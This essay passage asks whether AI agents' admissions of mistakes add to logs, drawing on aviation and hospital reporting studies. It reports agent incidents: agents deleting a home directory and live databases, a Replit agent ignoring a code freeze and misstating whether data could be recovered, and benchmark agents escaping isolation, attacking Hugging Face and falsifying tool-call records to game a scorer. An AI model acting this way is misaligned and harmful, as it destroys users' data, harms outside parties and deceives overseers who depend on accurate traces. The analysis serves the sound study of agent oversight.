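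It is unclear from the entry whether the agent or the developer noticed the mistake first, so this case can't count as an unprompted disclosure. The entry lists a Reddit post and two write-ups, which may all be based on the developer's account. It dates the incident to 28 July, but one write-up places it in early August. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, but nothing in the entry indicates that the agent sped this up.

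### Users who were already aware

A user who is watching may notice a mistake before the agent can report it. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot was working with Claude on a script to remove temporary files that agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Claude tested a safeguard against deleting the wrong folders. The safeguard flagged his home directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step then deleted it.

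Guillemot stopped the process too late to prevent the loss, but he recovered most of his data from several sources, including version control and session logs. The logs were therefore a partial backup as well as a record of what happened, and a short admission couldn't have replaced them as a backup.

Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, also knew what was happening. In February 2026 she gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it started deleting and archiving hundreds of messages. TechRadar reports that it did this even though she told it to stop. She needed a way to interrupt the agent more than she needed a better record or an admission from the agent.

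When people already know about the damage, an agent's account can still help them recover, but only if it is accurate. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software (Nolan, 2025). When questioned, the agent admitted running unauthorized commands and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. It also claimed to have panicked when its queries returned nothing. A full trace could confirm the commands, the instruction and the empty results, but not the panic.

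The agent reportedly also misstated whether the data could be recovered. Such a mistake can do more harm than saying nothing, because a user who believes the data is lost may stop looking for a copy or start rebuilding from scratch. An agent can describe its commands correctly and still be wrong about recovery, since that depends on backups it may not know about.

### The Hugging Face breach

An agent may also harm people outside the company that runs it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit security flaws in software. The agents were meant to work separately, without access to the open internet. But they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets.

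Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did. It published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach added up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report and got 17,613 actions, the first on 9 July. Those records showed what the agents had done to Hugging Face's systems but didn't identify the model.

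The evidence linking the breach to OpenAI's agents was in OpenAI's own records. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July. While investigating, it found credentials for Hugging Face and contacted the company so that it could replace them. The next day, nine days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the breach.

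OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw instances of unauthorized internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, and more warnings followed.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. |
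| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. | OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and linked it to the breach. | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and started containment. |

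Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the board's existence and importance still weren't apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response in early July, so a lack of records wasn't the only problem.

Whoever dismissed the June alert might also have dismissed a disclosure from an agent. But the alert concerned network activity, which staff could attribute to a cybersecurity test. A message from an agent stating that it was working outside its assigned task would have been harder to explain that way. OpenAI now plans to monitor agents' reasoning text more closely, which could reveal such statements even if the agents don't address them to anyone.

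### How investigators inferred the agents' motive

Early accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face turned out to be incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark and may not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do.

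Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then examined the agents' reasoning text and messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

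Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found a general way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject those answers. They hoped that other test runs stored on Hugging Face would show how the scorer decided which answers to reject. OpenAI hadn't implemented the transcript check.

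Hugging Face's logs alone could hardly have revealed this motive, because it depended on a false belief. An agent that opens a private dataset to find answers may leave the same entries as one that opens it to learn about the scorer. The models' own words added information missing from the logs, although the agents hadn't written them as disclosures.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the collection captured a little over 90% of that activity.

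The messages support the conclusion more strongly than reasoning text alone would, because the agents used them to divide up work. If one agent asked others to study the scorer and they did, investigators could trace the message's effect. Activity against Hugging Face also dropped on 12 July, which METR attributes partly to the lack of useful findings about the scorer. But many agents' runs ended at about the same time, which could explain much of the drop.

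METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, and these agents wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that its analysis was deceptive.

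METR couldn't run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents, so it couldn't test whether changing the model's instructions changed its behavior. The Decoder reports that METR considers such access necessary for a thorough investigation, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. It is still unclear why so many agents joined in. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents, but a researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

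Outside readers can check only part of the evidence. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations of reasoning text, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Agents that altered their traces

METR's findings also weaken the redundancy claim's premise that an agent can't control what its trace records. In at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%), agents falsified tool calls so that the trace showed one command while another ran. In one test, the recorded command should have returned the word "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST".

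The falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed how the agents prepared them. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but it couldn't rule them out. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The agents didn't seem to try to falsify their reasoning text, which openly discussed the tampering. For these entries, unlike most, the reasoning text was better evidence than the tool record. A system recorder that the agents couldn't alter could have captured the command that actually ran.

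### Who noticed and what they could establish

| Case | Who noticed first | What established the act | What the agent's account added | What was wrong or hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | People at the company | The provider's confirmation of the delete request | A possible reason | Whether the agent had guessed |
| 48,218 files | Apparently the agent | The missing files; Git's index listed names | The first warning | The original post has disappeared |
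| Family photos | Apparently the agent | The missing folder | The first warning and the command responsible | Why it treated the folder as empty |
| Opus 5 database | Unclear | The reported command and 22 missing tables | Unclear | The reports may share one source |
| Guillemot's home directory | The user | The missing files and the test's cleanup step | No known contribution | No account to check |
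| Replit | Apparently the user | The missing database and the agent's commands | An admission and a claimed reason | The "panic"; reportedly also whether recovery was possible |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's events, which OpenAI linked to its agents | Evidence of motive, from reasoning text and messages | Whether the reasoning text was complete; the agents were wrong about the scorer |

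These cases can't show how often agents disclose their mistakes, because the public hears about a mistake only if somebody notices it, publishes it and attracts attention. Silent repairs, like the one in the customer table, are unlikely to appear in the press, especially if they succeed.

The selection probably also favors agents that admit mistakes in striking language. Crane put the confession in the title of his post. The Reddit post about the 48,218 files drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, and the agent's message amused many readers. A dry list of deleted folders might have attracted less attention, even if it was more useful to the developer.

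Public cases may also make disclosure look less useful than it is. The developer would soon have noticed 48,218 missing files without being told. Admissions help more when the errors are less obvious, but people seldom have a reason to write about those cases.

Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, of which 10 destroy a whole database and 990 are minor. If journalists cover five of the large errors and none of the minor ones, the published cases will look the same whether agents disclose 1% or 90% of the minor errors. To estimate that rate, an operator would have to audit a random sample of ordinary runs, including those that seemed to go well.

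## What aviation and hospitals learned from keeping both kinds of record

Airlines collect data from aircraft instruments and encourage crews to report their mistakes. Hospitals keep a chart for every patient and ask staff to report harm. Both fields therefore offer evidence on whether one kind of record can replace the other. Flight data resembles an agent's logs more closely than a patient's chart does, because doctors and nurses write much of the chart themselves.

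### Flight data and crew reports

US airlines can run a voluntary program called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), which analyzes data from ordinary flights. Some aircraft recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Software on the ground compares the data with limits the airline has set, such as a maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on approach, and flags the flights that exceed them.

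A team that includes pilots then checks whether each flagged event was a real departure from normal flying. For example, the data may show an aircraft moving away from the radio beam that lines it up with a runway. That could be a serious error, or the crew may have been switching to a parallel runway. As with the entry "230 rows deleted", the measurement is accurate either way, and the team needs to know what the crew was supposed to do to tell the two apart.

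If the data isn't enough, the team can ask the crew. A "gatekeeper", usually a pilot chosen by the pilots' association, can find out who flew the aircraft and has to agree before anyone contacts the crew. An airline might only count the times an aircraft banked more than 45 degrees, but ask the crew about a bank of 60 degrees. The FAA's guidance describes these conversations as a way to learn about "the circumstances and causes of the event". That description doesn't show how often crews' answers explain an event or are right.

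Crews can also report a problem before anyone asks. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes a program in which airline employees report to a committee of representatives from the company, its workers and the FAA. The committee can interview people and recommend training, and the program generally uses corrective action instead of punishment.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the system's first 25 years, explains that the FAA wanted an independent operator because pilots might not trust the agency that enforces the rules. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or license suspension if they meet other conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year.

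The FAA writes that much of the information from employees "would otherwise be unobtainable", and it says almost the same about flight data in its FOQA guidance. NASA argues more specifically that reports can explain why a person made a mistake, and that they complement monitoring data. Both agencies run or support the programs they describe. Both kinds of record have lasted, but that doesn't prove aviation needs both.

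### What crew reports revealed

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on a night approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly avoided a mountain. The pilots discovered the mistake after landing and reported it to United's new internal reporting program, which warned the airline's other pilots. NASA notes that there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 descended too early at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that the TWA crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and misread a chart.

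The United report provided a warning from a flight that had caused no damage. But a modern flight-data program could also flag such a descent if it compared the aircraft's altitude with the minimum for the area. The case is therefore good evidence that reports can reveal near misses, but weaker evidence that they are the only way to find them.

Other reports describe hazards that flight data would probably not reveal. In 2023, ASRS issued an alert about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to continue. An FAA office confirmed that one published chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, and expected a correction within months. A crew could follow its chart exactly and leave a record of a normal flight. Another alert led Los Angeles airport to plan a larger painted "X" on some pavement, because the existing one was hard to identify in bad weather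 even though it met the standards.

Reports are less reliable for measurements. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. NASA generally doesn't investigate whether a report is accurate, and some people may report partly to reduce their own blame. The FAA therefore recommends using ASRS to identify hazards but generally not to measure trends.

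Crews may also report events that they expect the flight data to reveal. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, notes that many flight-data programs include incentives to file a written report when a flight may have triggered an alert. The airline would probably have found these events anyway, but the reports can still help explain them.

Flight data can sometimes explain a problem too, if an airline combines data from many flights. If descents are too steep, the airline can check whether this happens with every kind of aircraft at one airport or with one kind of aircraft everywhere. The FAA considers combined data more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the causes of recurring problems. Combined data can also show how widespread a problem is, which one crew's report usually can't.

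### Harm that hospital staff didn't report

Two US studies compared staff reports with a review of patients' records. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) applied three methods to the same 795 admissions at three large hospitals: the hospitals' own voluntary reporting, an automated search of discharge codes (the standard codes for a patient's diagnoses and treatments), and a review of patients' records.

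The third method, the Global Trigger Tool, works like a search for suspicious entries in a log. Trained reviewers look for "triggers" in a patient's chart, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. A trigger only suggests that something went wrong, so the reviewers investigate whether medical care harmed the patient, and a doctor has to approve their conclusion.

The second study is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Investigators started with harmful events they had found in patients' records, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported them.

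| | Classen and colleagues | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 795 admissions in October 2004 | 780 patients in Medicare, a public insurance program, discharged in October 2008 |
| Harmful events compared | 393 | 293 |
| Found by record review | 354 | 293 |
| Found from discharge codes | 35 | Part of the record review |
| Reported by staff | 4 | 40 |
| Found by record review and also reported | Not published | 40 |

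In both studies, staff reports missed most of the harm, including serious harm. The HHS investigators estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14% of harmful events nationally. The 18 most serious events in their sample had caused death or permanent disability, and staff had reported only 2 of them. In a closer check at one of the hospitals Classen and colleagues studied, the Global Trigger Tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, while voluntary reports identified none.

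The studies provide less evidence about what reports add to the records. The three counts in the 2011 study add up to exactly the total of 393 events, so either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. If the methods never overlapped, staff reports revealed four events that the others had missed, about 1% of the total. The HHS study doesn't provide a comparable figure because it started from the records and would have left out any event that appeared only in a report.

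The exact percentages may be off for other reasons too. All the researchers in the 2011 study had some connection to the institute that developed the Global Trigger Tool, and the institute paid for part of the work. In the HHS study, hospitals had to look for reports roughly two years after the events and may not have found or disclosed them all. Neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap.

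A later review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm that investigators could find in the charts, even when other surveillance systems were counted along with staff reports. Because it counted those other systems, its result isn't comparable with the earlier 14%. An agent's trace, like a chart, can contain evidence of a mistake that nobody finds.

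### What the hospital counts leave out

Both studies counted harm to patients, so they left out near misses, which cause none. If a nurse notices a wrong dose before giving it to the patient, a report could help the hospital prevent the next mistake, but it wouldn't add to the studies' count of harmful events that staff had reported. The studies therefore underestimate how useful reports are for finding near misses, though they don't show that staff report near misses often.

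They also don't measure how well reports explain an event. The HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event. The administrators valued the reports mainly because people directly involved gave more detail about the patient, the circumstances and the possible causes. But 16 administrators said that reports often needed further investigation before they were useful. Of the 40 reported events, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change in policy.

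The 40 reports also aren't a count of people admitting their own mistakes. Nurses discovered 24 of the events by observing patients during ordinary care, and someone else may have caused the harm. In aviation and hospitals, both witnesses and the people responsible file voluntary reports, whereas an agent's disclosure concerns its own work.

### Would AI agents report more than people do?

Hospital staff have reasons to stay silent that agents don't share. HealthExec's *OIG* describes a survey of 567,703 hospital workers, in which 54% said that a report "feels like the person is being written up, not the problem". Almost half worried that their employers held mistakes against them. Administrators in the HHS study also suspected that staff sometimes lacked time to report. An agent has no job to protect, and an operator can easily ask it for a report after every run.

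In hospitals, however, the main problem was probably that staff didn't consider events reportable, rather than fear or lack of time. When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked why events hadn't been reported, administrators said that for 62% of all events, staff probably hadn't considered them reportable. Another 25% were events that staff usually report but hadn't reported this time. Reporting all of that second group would have raised the reporting rate from 14% to only 38%. These explanations are the administrators' guesses, but they match a problem with agents, which may get a success message after a harmful action and have no obvious reason to mention it.

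Fear of blame can discourage people from reporting mistakes, and training with rewards could have a similar effect on agents. If a grader scores a run lower when the agent admits a mistake, the model could learn to leave out such admissions. Hospitals and airlines try to separate reporting from punishment, and developers could do something similar by not lowering the score for an honest admission.

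An agent's report is likely to add fewer facts than a pilot's. A pilot can report that a painted sign was hard to see, which no instrument recorded. An agent gets almost all its information about a task through its context, which the operator can store. If two documents gave the agent conflicting instructions, a full log would contain both, but the agent could still save time by pointing out the conflict.

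An agent may not report its reasons accurately, since experiments on models' knowledge of themselves have had mixed results. People can also be wrong about why they made a mistake, so agents differ from them in degree. If an agent's error recurs, investigators can rerun the model with a changed prompt to look for the cause, which they can't do with a flight crew.

### Practices that could work for agents

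Operators could use data to decide when to ask a question, as FOQA does. In the invented run, software could flag that the agent deleted 230 rows when the user asked for 200, then ask the agent why while the full session was still available. The answer could suggest a cause to test, but the operator should count the missing customers in the table, just as an airline takes an altitude from the recorder, not the pilot's memory.

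Hospitals also offer a reason to specify what counts as a reportable mistake. In the HHS sample, staff reported every patient fall, which hospitals often focus on in their safety work, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Agents may respond similarly, since Xu and colleagues got much more new information by asking for named categories than by asking for an ordinary summary. An operator could therefore tell an agent to report every deletion that affects more records than the user requested, even if the agent has restored the records.

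More reports would also take more time to read. NASA received an average of 408 reports per working day in 2023, and two analysts screen each one. Agents could easily produce far more than that, and people might start to ignore the reports. A narrow list of reportable events would help with this too, because if an agent reports every small correction, people could miss a serious mistake among hundreds of trivial ones.

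Even with a clear list, an operator can't use the number of reports to estimate how many mistakes agents make. The number could rise because agents made more mistakes or because they reported a larger share of them. An audit of randomly chosen sessions, like the review of hospital admissions by Classen and colleagues, would help show which.

The Global Trigger Tool suggests a way to audit sessions without reading every line. An antidote in a hospital chart may mean that a patient received too much of a drug, and a restore command in an agent's trace may likewise mean that the agent deleted something by mistake. A reviewer who searched for such commands in the invented run would find the 28 restored customers and could then look for the other two.
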